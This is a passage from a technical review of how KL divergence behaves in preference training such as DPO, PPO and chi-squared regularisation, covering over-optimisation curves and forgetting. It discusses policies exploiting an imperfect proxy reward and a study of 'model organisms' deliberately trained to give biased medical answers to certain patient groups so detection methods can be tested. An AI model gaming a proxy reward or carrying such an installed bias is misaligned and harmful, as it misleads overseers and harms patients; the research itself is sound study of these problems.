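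Their explanation for SimPO's smaller shift is doubtful. They argue that a pair stops contributing to training once it reaches the target margin $\gamma$. If so, a larger $\gamma$ should have allowed a larger shift, but they found that changing $\gamma$ made little difference.

They also report that a smaller $\beta$ reduced the change in opinions under DPO, whereas Nath and colleagues found that a smaller $\beta$ increased KL. Kruzhilov's SGD runs show that a very small $\beta$ can keep a policy near its reference, but under Adam this should happen only at much smaller values. The two results may conflict only because one measures opinions and the other measures KL.

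### Two opposite schedules for the penalty

Researchers who vary the KL penalty over an online run disagree about when it should be strong. In *Beyond Pairs*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) favor a strong penalty early. Their method, GraphDPO, extends DPO to several ranked responses per prompt, which the policy generates during training. The penalty is meant to steady the start of training, so its weight warms up and then decays to zero by the end.

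The results do not test this schedule. GraphDPO scored 92.4 percent on school mathematics problems and DPO scored 87.1 percent, but the two methods use different losses. Liu, Sun and colleagues closely examine a different schedule, which applies to a separate term that rewards verified solutions. That term raised accuracy by three points with two sampled responses per prompt, but by only 0.3 points with eight.

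The penalty may not have worked as intended. The paper's formula averages the per-token log-ratios over the policy's own responses. If the training code differentiates this formula as printed, the gradient does not depend on the reference, which is the error that Tang and Munos describe. Because the formula divides by each response's length, the only average effect of the gradient is then to push the policy towards longer responses. The code may compute the term differently.

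Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OThink-MR1*, argue for a weak penalty early and a strong one late. They think a strong penalty at the start keeps the policy from exploring, while a weak one later lets it change drastically and become unstable. They used GRPO to train models that answer questions about images, with rewards that a program could check.

They describe the weight as starting small and gradually increasing, but in their formula it starts halfway between its minimum and maximum, falls to the minimum over the first 30 percent of training and then climbs to the maximum. The weight goes from 0.01 to 0 and then to 0.02 for geometry problems, and from 0.07 to 0.04 and then to 0.1 for counting objects.

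| Model and task | Constant weight | Changing weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B, counting | 64.5% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, counting | 76.5% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, geometry | 30.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, geometry | 42.0% | 45.5% |

The changing weight did better in every case, but the counting results cannot support the argument for starting with a weak penalty. In the counting experiments, the constant weight was 0.04, the minimum of the schedule, so the changing penalty was never weaker than the constant one and was nearly twice as strong at the beginning. The gain in those experiments must have come from a stronger penalty or from chance.

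Geometry is a fairer test because the changing weight averages 0.0085 over the run, close to the constant weight of 0.01. The smaller model's gain of four points is about 31 of the 753 test questions, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The result also doesn't show whether the weak early penalty or the strong late one helped.

The two schedules differ less in their effect on the first steps than they seem to, because the KL penalty's gradient is zero at the reference. The penalty's pull on the policy depends on the weight times the drift, and at the start there is almost no drift. A strong early weight matters from the second step on, when it can stop several steps from adding up to a jump. If the weight is strong late in training instead, it can pull the policy back towards the reference after it has moved.

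### Does the path matter if the distance is the same?

The case that early jumps do harm is strongest for offline training, where each pair in a fixed dataset shows which of two existing responses is better. Once the policy writes text very different from those responses, the loss no longer measures the quality of what it writes. If the policy jumps early, this is true for most of training.

DPO also can do little to repair a bad start. If the first steps separate winners from losers but make the policy's own text less fluent, the gradient weights on those pairs will have shrunk, so the pairs will have little effect on later steps. In online training, the policy would sample the damaged text, and the reward model and the KL penalty could both push the policy away from it.

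However, a slow run that reaches the same distance ends up just as far from its data. Fast early movement is also normal, since the pairs usually have their largest weights before the policy has learned them. Even in the spring model of online training, where nothing goes wrong, the policy moves fastest at the start.

To settle the question, researchers would need to compare runs that reach the same final KL on sampled responses by different paths. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison for preference training.

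*SP3O* (2026) comes closest to testing whether an early jump does harm. It trained a language model to be less toxic with several methods, including DPO, and plotted toxicity against KL at different learning rates. Lowering the learning rate improved DPO's curve down to $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and the other methods' curves down to $10^{-5}$. This implies that above those rates, faster runs produced more toxic models at the same KL. However, the learning rate affects every step, so the harm may have come from later steps rather than the first ones. The KL values also come from Schulman's estimator, which Amini and colleagues found to be unstable.

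Other comparisons change more than how the KL grows during training. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), standard DPO reached its best win rate early in the first epoch while its KL kept rising. A version that discouraged long answers drifted slowly from the reference policy and kept improving. The paper's explanation is that standard DPO quickly learned to write longer answers, which the judge favoured, and then failed to learn subtler preferences. If so, the length control would explain the improvement whether or not the slower drift helped.

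*Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) has a similar limitation. Changing the training pairs to highlight the critical differences between responses made KL on held-out winning responses rise more sharply and further. Adding a new weighting to the loss made the curve steadier. With Mistral-7B, the full method scored 20.8 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15.1 percent for DPO, but both the data and the loss differed from DPO's.

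Testing directly whether an abrupt start leaves the model worse would need little more than ordinary DPO runs. One could train the same model on the same pairs at the same $\beta$, once with a long warm-up and once with none, and save checkpoints often. One would then compare checkpoints from the two runs that have equal KL on sampled responses, and repeat this over several seeds.

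## How quality changes with distance from the reference

When researchers train against an imperfect reward, quality tends to rise, peak and then fall as KL grows, while the score under that reward keeps improving. This pattern is the strongest experimental support for the advice to keep KL low, but the KL at which quality peaks differs between models and training methods.

### A law in the square root of KL

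In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the rise and fall in quality with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead of human raters, because enough human ratings would have been too expensive. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and Gao and colleagues used most of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 language model against a proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for the language model's responses.

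They did this in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, draws $n$ responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Best-of-$n$ has a KL of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\mathrm{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{best\text{-}of\text{-}}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

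where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The square root is a natural scale because KL grows with the square of the movement near the reference. The PPO formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails very close to the reference. The best-of-$n$ formula passed a stricter test. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats.

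The PPO curve peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$, and it always has the same shape when KL and gain are expressed as fractions of their values at the peak. The policy reaches 85 percent of the maximum gain at a quarter of the peak KL and 95 percent at half. Past the peak, 92 percent of the maximum gain remains at twice the peak KL, 61 percent at four times, and none at 7.4 times. If the law holds, engineers lose little by stopping well short of the peak.

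The quality of the reward model largely determined where the peak lay. In the PPO runs, $a$ was the same for all proxy sizes and only $b$ changed. Training the proxy on more comparisons also improved the gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for the amount of data, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

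### A KL penalty compared with stopping early

Most of these PPO runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the proxy score at a given KL rose but the gold score did not change, so the gap between them widened. The penalty also made the gold score level off sooner, much like stopping an unpenalised run early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

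On this evidence, a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference but does not improve the quality gained per nat. That limit can still be useful. The online Pythia runs stayed stable with a KL penalty but often over-optimised with an entropy bonus. PPO's own limit on each update also slows drift from the reference. It seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though Gao and colleagues do not know why.

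### The hump in DPO, IPO and SLiC

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it produces a similar hump. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a later paper by the lead author of the original DPO paper, compared DPO with two related losses, IPO and SLiC. All three depend on the same quantity, $u = \beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$:

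| Loss | Formula | Behaviour at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma(u)$ | Keeps widening the gap between log-ratios, ever more weakly |
| IPO | $(u-1)^2$ | Aims for a gap of 10 nats and pulls back beyond it |
| SLiC | $\max(0, 1-u)$ | Stops pushing at 10 nats |

They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one epoch on 92,000 pairs from TL;DR, with seven values of $\beta$ for each loss. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out prompts. The main plots use the policy-first KL, presumably computed on sampled responses, since they sampled from each policy at a temperature of 1 for the evaluation.

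As KL increased, win rates rose and then fell for all three losses. This pattern appeared even among final checkpoints, which differ in $\beta$ but not in the number of training steps, so longer training cannot explain it. (AlphaDPO's four checkpoints could not rule out that explanation.) The standard error of a single win rate is about three percentage points, but the pattern recurred across losses and model sizes. It also appeared in Gemma 2 2B trained on the HH dialogues with DPO and SLiC.

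At low values of $\beta$, most of the 6.9B runs scored best a quarter of the way through the epoch and then declined as KL kept rising. At a batch size of 128, that point is at about step 180, soon after the 150-step learning-rate warm-up ended. The checkpoints were too far apart to locate the peak exactly.

The 1B model drifted much further from the reference than the larger ones at the same $\beta$, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. The 6.9B model over-optimised less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. IPO generally kept KL lower than DPO did, while SLiC performed much like DPO. IPO probably differs because it is the only one of the three that narrows a pair's gap after it has grown too wide.

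The effect of model size in DPO can be reconciled with the results of Gao and colleagues. Their two policies peaked at almost the same KL, but they found that the size of the reward model matters. In DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a smaller policy means a smaller reward model.

### What the training statistics miss

Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's win rate and either its training loss or how accurately its implicit reward ranked response pairs. IPO appeared to show a relation only because larger models did better on both measures. Engineers therefore cannot use these statistics to find where win rate peaks and need to evaluate the model's responses.

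A second set of plots replaces KL with the square root of the negative mean log-ratio on held-out winning responses. Rafailov and colleagues treat the negative mean log-ratio as an approximation to the reference-first KL because they had fine-tuned the reference on winning responses. The plots show the same hump, so summaries were better when the probability of winning responses fell moderately and worse when it fell a lot. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that some fall is necessary for improvement, but the plots show only that the two occurred together.

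Exploiting length does not fully explain the decline either. With a length penalty added to DPO, the 2.8B model still over-optimised, and at low KL it scored below the model trained without the penalty. This result weakens the suggestion from earlier work on DPO that controlling length lets a policy keep improving.

They attribute this to the finite set of preference pairs, which leaves the loss under-constrained, much as Song and colleagues argue. To illustrate, they used a small recurrent network that chose paths through a tree. They fine-tuned it on three paths, then trained it on a single preference between two of them. With all three losses, a substantial share of the probability moved to paths that were not in the data. Repeated DPO runs spread that probability differently, as one would expect if many policies fit the data equally well.

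### How well the law fits

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the PPO law to their results, using the win rate in place of the gold score. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the form Gao and colleagues found for best-of-$n$, fitted about as well as the PPO law. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, but they don't favour the PPO formula. That formula also cannot be right far beyond the peak, because it falls without limit at high KL and a win rate cannot go below zero.

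These experiments used fairly small models by today's standards, and Rafailov and colleagues left larger ones to future work. In September 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* still cited the same two papers for the rise and fall in quality. Comparable sweeps on newer and larger models appear to be scarce, so the KL values at these peaks don't reliably predict where quality would peak for those models.

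### Why equal KL can mean unequal quality

KL measures how much a policy has changed, not whether it has improved. Suppose one policy writes only the best tenth of the reference's responses and another only the worst tenth, each in their original proportions. Both have a KL of $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats. Averaging over prompts also hides how the change is spread across them. A policy that moves 2 nats on every prompt has the same average as one that moves 20 nats on a tenth of the prompts and does not change on the rest.

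In experiments by Gao and colleagues, PPO used far more KL than best-of-$n$ both to improve and to over-optimise, although PPO reached a higher peak gold score. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score. They conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between algorithms. A change unrelated to the reward adds KL without affecting the score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially.

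Comparing two methods at a single checkpoint can also mislead, because one may move away from the reference faster. Suppose both follow the same PPO curve, which peaks at 20 nats, and the faster method always has four times the KL of the slower one. At an early checkpoint, the slower method is at 5 nats with 85 percent of the maximum gain, and the faster one is at the peak. Later, the slower method reaches the peak, while the faster one is at 80 nats and has fallen to 61 percent. The ranking reverses even though both methods have the same gain at any given KL.

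This could also explain why SimPO scored better at the higher KL on Mistral-Base, since both of its runs may have been on the rising side of the curve. To tell a better method from a faster one, researchers need to compare whole curves, which requires several checkpoints and values of $\beta$ for each method.

### The case that KL is too weak a penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is the wrong penalty when the preference data cover some responses well and others hardly at all. They measure how well the data cover a policy by the average probability ratio

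$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so very large ratios count for much less. The table compares two policies with nearly equal KL.

| Policy | KL | $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Writes only a third of the reference's responses, in their original proportions | 1.10 nats | 3 |
| Writes one response 10 percent of the time that the reference writes once in a million | 1.06 nats | about 10,000 |

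Data sampled from the reference would almost never contain the rare response in the second row, so any reward estimate for it is a guess. The coefficient $C$ limits how much such guesses can matter. If $e(x,y)$ is the error of the reward estimate, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,|e|\right] \le \sqrt{C(\pi)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]}.$$

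The average error on the policy's responses can be up to $\sqrt{C}$ times the typical error on the reference's. This factor is 1.7 for the first policy and 100 for the second. Up to a constant shift and scaling, $C$ is the chi-squared divergence, so penalising that divergence keeps the policy where the reward estimate is reliable.

### What chi-squared regularisation changes in the loss

The method, called $\chi$PO, changes one function in DPO. With $z = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, it replaces $\log z$ with $\phi(z) = z + \log z$:

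$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\mathrm{PO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\phi(z_w) - \beta\,\phi(z_l)\big)\big].$$

The full version also clips the difference inside the sigmoid. The $z$ comes from a chi-squared penalty and the logarithm from a KL penalty. Huang and colleagues keep the KL penalty because a chi-squared penalty alone can push probabilities to exactly zero, where the derivation of a DPO-style loss fails.

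The added chi-squared term greatly reduces how much a response's probability can increase. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimum under a KL penalty alone can multiply a response's probability by up to about 22,000. Adding the chi-squared term lowers that limit to about 11.

$\chi$PO's loss on a single pair has the same restraining effect, but only on increases in probability. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, DPO has to make the winner more than three billion times as likely to give the pair a preference probability of 0.9 without changing the loser. $\chi$PO has to make the winner only 20 times as likely. If only the loser's probability changes, it must fall by a factor of more than a billion under both losses.

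The new term also shifts weight towards the winner. It multiplies each response's gradient by $1 + z$, so a winner that has doubled in probability is weighted by 3 and a loser that has halved by 1.5, while DPO weights both equally. This should counteract likelihood displacement early in training. But if both responses have already lost most of their probability, $z$ is close to zero for both and the loss is nearly the same as DPO's.

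### What Huang and colleagues prove

Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their main theorem states that with $n$ preference pairs and a well-chosen $\beta$, the trained policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi') - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi')}{n}}$$

for any policy $\pi'$ chosen for comparison, where $J$ is the true expected reward. The result is therefore nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well. Since $C = 1$ for the reference, it should also never be much worse than the reference. For DPO, the comparable guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent.

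The proof assumes that both responses in each pair came from the reference policy, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that training finds the best fit. It also assumes that the model can represent the optimum of the new objective and that the rewards inside the loss are bounded. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve such a guarantee for general preferences, which need not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

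The guarantee is also weak at the distances common in practice. $C$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, because the average of a ratio is at least the exponential of its average logarithm. A policy 10 nats from the reference therefore has a $C$ of at least 22,000, and one 45 nats away, like the smaller DPO model of Song and colleagues, has a $C$ above $10^{19}$. No dataset is large enough to make the bound useful for such a policy.

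Huang and colleagues use four responses to illustrate the failure of DPO. The reference policy produces a safe response with reward 0.5 half the time and a worthless one nearly all the rest of the time. It also produces two rare responses, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0, and the learner starts with no information about which is which. If each rare response has a probability of 0.5 percent, about 13 percent of datasets with 100 pairs contain neither, and training on one of these datasets may then favour the rare response with reward 0.

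In that case, at a $\beta$ of 0.1, DPO's solution produces the bad response 60 percent of the time and has a true average reward of 0.20, below the reference's 0.26. $\chi$PO's produces it 3 percent of the time and scores 0.47. Raising DPO's $\beta$ to 0.2 lifts its score to 0.42, so in an example this small, tuning closes most of the gap. But as the dataset grows and the rare responses become rarer, DPO approaches the safe response's reward far more slowly than $\chi$PO, even with the best $\beta$ for each.

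### Chi-squared regularisation in training

Huang and colleagues tested both losses on Pythia 1B with the TL;DR data. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the table gives average win rates with standard errors over three seeds.

| $\beta$ | Epochs | $\chi$PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
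| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

At the usual setting, a $\beta$ of 0.05 and one epoch, the difference is within the noise. $\chi$PO tolerates long training and a low $\beta$ far better, although it also declined over four epochs at the higher $\beta$. Huang and colleagues describe it as robust over two orders of magnitude of $\beta$, but these results cover only one.

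$\chi$PO also had a much lower KL than DPO at the same $\beta$. But the same $\beta$ imposes a stronger penalty in $\chi$PO, so this result does not show that $\chi$PO gains more quality per nat. Comparing the two at equal KL would distinguish a better trade-off between quality and KL from slower drift away from the reference.

Çağatan and Akgün write that they could not reproduce these results. They mention this only in passing and do not describe what they tried, so it is unclear whether the method or their implementation was at fault. But they also used Pythia 1B and TL;DR, so their failure to reproduce the results is a reason for caution until another group repeats the experiment.

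### Regularising internal representations

Chi-squared regularisation still compares the probabilities of texts, so it treats a harmless rewording like any other change. In *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose comparing the models' internal representations instead. They point out that "Hi there" is close in meaning to "Good morning to you" but closer in its tokens to "Hit there". Similarly, in the single-token DPO experiments, a change of spelling could produce a larger KL than a reversed answer.

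GANPO adds a term to DPO or a similar loss. For each preference pair, it takes the final-layer hidden states of the policy and the reference on both responses. A discriminator, a small network trained alongside the policy, learns to tell the two models' hidden states apart, while the policy learns to make them hard to distinguish. This avoids computing a divergence directly, which would require probability densities that hidden states do not have.

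GANPO uses separate discriminators for winning and losing responses. The discriminator for winners learns to score the reference's states on the winner highest, the policy's states on the winner second, and the reference's states on the loser lowest. The discriminator for losers learns the same order with winner and loser swapped. The discriminators therefore also learn which responses people preferred.

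Jiang and colleagues report that GANPO consistently improved AlpacaEval 2 results across several model architectures with modestly more computation. They also report that it made the models more robust to noise from random sampling and to unfamiliar inputs, with comparable performance on other tasks.

The term has two limitations as a control on drift. It compares hidden states on responses from the dataset, so like DPO it does not penalise what the policy itself generates. It also matches the overall distribution of hidden states rather than the states for each response, so individual responses can change while the distribution stays similar. Plotting win rate against KL on sampled responses, with and without the term, would show whether the term raises the peak win rate or only delays the decline.

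## Whether low KL preserves the model's other abilities

People also recommend keeping KL low to protect abilities that the preference data do not cover, such as arithmetic and factual recall. In the IRPO experiments, a Llama model's score on school mathematics fell by more than 20 points with each of the five loss functions, but without KL measurements we can't tell how the drop relates to drift. A low KL might indicate little forgetting even if adding a KL penalty does not prevent forgetting, so the evidence for KL as an indicator has to be considered separately from the evidence for the penalty.

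### KL as a predictor of forgetting

The clearest evidence for a link comes from teaching models new tasks, not from preference training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained language models on tasks such as mathematics and tool use, with reinforcement learning and with supervised fine-tuning. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. Forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, measured on prompts from the new task. They argue that reinforcement learning strengthens responses the model already writes, so among the many policies that solve a task, it tends to find one close to the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning can move the model towards text it would rarely have written.

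*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting in Llama and Qwen models. It attributes the advantage to on-policy data (responses the model writes during training), not to the KL penalty often included in reinforcement learning. The two findings are compatible, because training on the model's own responses can keep KL low without a penalty, and low KL goes along with less forgetting.

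Both papers mainly use tasks with answers that can be checked, so their results may not carry over to human preferences. Shenfeld and colleagues did test SimPO, which behaved more like supervised fine-tuning than like reinforcement learning. That fits their account, since SimPO learns from a fixed dataset. Having the model write the responses before training starts may not be enough to preserve its other abilities. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the responses in its SimPO training pairs but still lost 21 points on school mathematics at the higher learning rate.

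### Three tasks and one KL curve

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, tracked KL and three abilities during the same preference-training runs. (This is a different study from the Hybrid-DPO paper by Yuan, Yu and colleagues.) Yuan first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on questions about companies' financial filings. Preference training then used DPO with length-normalised log-ratios, a $\beta$ of 0.5 and a supervised term that raises the probability of winning responses. Each of the eight runs used a different random seed and lasted 180 steps. Yuan used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, in 8 of the model's 32 layers.

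About 70 percent of the training pairs set a long analytical answer against a shorter one without its numbers and dates. The others set a correct call to a software tool against a call to the wrong tool. Each of the three tests had 160 items:

- In extraction, the model had to copy a company's stock symbol, a section number and a date from a passage.
- In tool calling, it had to write a structured call with the right tool and company.
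- In routing, it had to reply with one of five category labels.

The preference data included tool calls but no examples of the other two tasks.

Yuan saved checkpoints when the gap between winning and losing responses reached set values, so the step numbers vary by seed. The table gives average accuracy over the eight seeds. KL is KL(policy ‖ reference), computed over the full vocabulary in nats per token.

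| Checkpoint | KL | Extraction | Tool calling | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 97.5% | 98.8% | 93.8% |
| Steps 24–30 | 0.022 | 99.5% | 93.9% | 81.6% |
| Steps 84–98 | 0.057 | 98.8% | 89.1% | 58.7% |
| Steps 112–138 | 0.083 | 97.9% | 93.0% | 62.6% |
| Step 180 | 0.082 | 97.0% | 95.2% | 63.6% |

The declines in the model's other abilities did not track KL. Tool calling and routing were both at their worst when KL was 0.057, and both recovered somewhat as KL rose to 0.083. Late in training, KL stayed level while tool calling gained another two points. By the end, routing had lost 30 points, tool calling 3.5 and extraction about half a point.

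However, Yuan measured KL only along the correct answers to the extraction items. The comparison is therefore fair only for extraction, where low KL did accompany a small loss. Yuan acknowledges that KL on routing prompts may have been much higher. An engineer watching this curve would not have seen that routing was failing, because the curve covered only extraction.

The log probability of the correct answers, which Yuan computed for all three tasks, is a better indicator of lost accuracy. By the end of training it had fallen by 0.15 nats per token for extraction, 1.04 for tool calling and 1.47 for routing. The tasks rank in the same order by loss of accuracy, but the losses are not proportional to these falls. The log probability fell 1.4 times as much for routing as for tool calling, while accuracy fell nearly nine times as much.

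The mismatch may arise partly because the model always chose its most likely token in these tests. If a correct label has a probability of 0.51 and a wrong one 0.49, swapping the two probabilities changes the answer at a KL of only 0.0008 nats. If the correct token starts at 0.99 and falls to 0.60, the KL is 1.2 nats and the answer stays the same. Accuracy under this kind of decoding depends on how close the alternatives were before training, which KL does not measure.

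There were also two kinds of routing error. Invented labels, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", peaked at 20 percent of replies at the third row of the table and then fell to 11 percent. Valid but wrong labels rose throughout, from 18 percent at the second row to 26 percent at the end. The rate of valid but wrong labels follows the KL curve more closely than total accuracy does, although it kept rising after KL levelled off.

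### Early losses and late recoveries

An additional checkpoint at step 20 gives some evidence on early jumps. By then routing had already lost 8.6 points, and tool calling had lost 6.9, about half of which it recovered by the end of training. Yuan notes that some of the early damage may come from using a constant learning rate with no warm-up. A run with a warm-up would show whether that damage was avoidable.

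Accuracy also varied far more across seeds than KL did. At step 180, KL averaged 0.082 with a standard deviation of 0.008, while routing accuracy ranged from 49 to 77 percent. So two runs with nearly the same KL curve on extraction answers could produce quite different models.

Some apparent losses of ability were changes in format. With strict matching, extraction accuracy in the third row of the table would have been 62 percent instead of 99, because the model had begun to write "1" where the reference answer had "Item 1". It had mostly stopped doing this by the end. Similar format changes could help explain why laboratories disagree so widely about how much DPO lowers mathematics scores.

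Yuan suggests that performance drops more on tasks whose format is further from the long prose answers that dominate the preference data. Routing fits this idea because its answers are bare labels. Extraction fits less well, since the data had no examples of its short structured answers either. Its performance may have held up because at least half of its items concerned a company and a section that also appeared in the preference data. Three tasks are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

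The supervised term kept the probability of winning responses roughly constant, so nearly all the growth in the gap came from losing responses. Their log probability fell by 5.9 nats per token, measured in the same setting as the KL, yet the KL on extraction answers was only 0.08. Yuan did not train without the supervised term, so its effect on the three tasks is unknown.

The numbers in the table also come from two versions of each model. Yuan trained and tested with weights compressed to four bits but computed KL with uncompressed weights. The gap between winners and losers was 2.4 times as large in the compressed version, so the KL of the compressed models may have differed too.

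### Adding a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning

An experiment that changes the KL penalty directly gives better evidence of its effects. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) ran such an experiment in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. In AI research, a model organism is a language model that researchers deliberately train to have a particular flaw so they can test whether their methods find it. Wang and colleagues argue that these tests are informative only if the rest of the model stays intact, so they looked for training methods that install a flaw without damaging other abilities.

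Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to give biased answers to multiple-choice medical questions. One set of models diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis in women regardless of the evidence, another chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third chose low doses for Asian patients. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to imitate the biased answers, while DPO used the biased answer as the preferred response. For patients outside the targeted group, training favoured the original answer.

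Wang and colleagues selected only the models that showed the bias often enough for the intended patients and rarely enough for others. Among these, DPO models kept more of the starting model's accuracy on general medical questions than supervised models did: 88 versus 74 percent for the age bias, 99 versus 89 percent for the race bias, and 96 versus 79 percent for the gender bias.

They guessed that DPO's implicit KL anchor was responsible. To test this, they added 0.1 times the policy-first KL divergence from the starting model to the supervised loss. The table shows medical accuracy as a share of the starting model's, averaged over the training configurations that installed the bias. The last column shows how many such configurations each method had, in the same order as the preceding columns.

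| Bias | Supervised | Supervised with KL penalty | DPO | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 73% | 75% | 85% | 1, 3 and 2 of 12 |
| Race | 91% | 91% | 100% | 1, 3 and 5 of 6 |
| Gender | 84% | 83% | 96% | 3, 3 and 6 of 6 |

The penalty changed medical accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points, while DPO was 9 to 12 points better than plain supervised training. Wang and colleagues conclude that DPO's advantage is "not simply a KL effect". The penalty also barely changed general knowledge or chat quality. The largest change was in how closely the models' written reasoning resembled the starting model's. For the race bias, the similarity score rose from 0.80 to 0.90, but the confidence intervals overlap. The penalty did increase the number of configurations in which training installed the bias.

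The samples are too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the penalty. For two of the three biases, only one configuration of plain supervised training passed, and the interval for DPO's medical accuracy on the age bias is plus or minus 42 points.

The penalty was also probably too weak to restrain the policy where it applied. Suppose the biased answer is a single token that the starting model chooses 25 percent of the time. If the policy gives it probability $p$ and keeps the other answers in proportion, the loss is

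$$-\log p + 0.1\left(p\log\frac{p}{0.25} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{0.75}\right).$$

This is lowest when $p$ is about 0.9999. The policy would move almost as far as it would without a penalty, and the KL at that token would be about 1.4 nats either way. The published comparison lists retention scores but no KL values, so it does not show whether the penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, or by how much.

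The penalty also covered only the tokens of the training responses. Wang and colleagues trained the models to answer without reasoning, then asked them to reason step by step in the medical tests. The penalty therefore applied to the answers that training was meant to change, but not to the reasoning that should have stayed the same. A fairer test would compute KL on the model's own responses to unrelated medical questions, with several penalty weights.

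### What else could explain DPO's advantage

A reference inside DPO's loss does not limit drift in what the policy writes, so the idea that it acts as an implicit anchor was doubtful from the start. Wang and colleagues' own experiments with plain DPO support this doubt. Their main DPO runs included a supervised term on winning responses with a weight of 0.5. Without that term, but with the reference still in the loss, only 1 of 18 configurations installed the age or race bias successfully. At the higher learning rates, models repeated a single token or stopped after a few words. Across all the runs without the term, 43 percent of responses for the age bias and 70 percent for the race bias contained no readable answer.

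The learning rate is a plausible alternative explanation. Supervised runs used rates from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$, and DPO runs used rates from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$, because each method worked only within its own range. With an optimiser such as Adam, higher rates mean larger updates, so DPO may have preserved more of the model's other abilities just because it could install the bias with smaller updates.

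A further experiment does suggest that moving back towards the starting model helps. Wang and colleagues took models trained with DPO and scaled down the LoRA update by a factor $q$, which is the same as averaging the trained weights with the original ones. In one model with the age bias, this raised medical accuracy from 82 to as much as 97 percent of the starting model's. The bias was as strong at a $q$ of 0.8 as with the full update and became too weak only at 0.6 or below. So some of the movement away from the starting model had reduced accuracy without strengthening the bias that training was meant to install.

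The benefit was smaller when averaged over all successful models. Scaling down the update raised medical accuracy from 88 to 92 percent of the starting model's for the age bias and from 96 to 97 percent for the gender bias, but lowered it slightly for the race bias. The experiment also changes distance in weight space rather than KL, although both should shrink together.

### From a KL bound to a bound on knowledge

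Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) give a theoretical argument in *Style-Debiased DPO* that a policy close to its reference must keep most of the knowledge stored in the reference. The optimal policy's KL from the reference is at most $\Delta r/\beta$, where $\Delta r$ is its gain in expected reward. They state that, under a mild assumption, this KL limits how much of that knowledge can change.

Pinsker's inequality turns a limit on KL into a limit on behaviour. Let $A$ be any set of responses, such as all the correct answers to a question. Then

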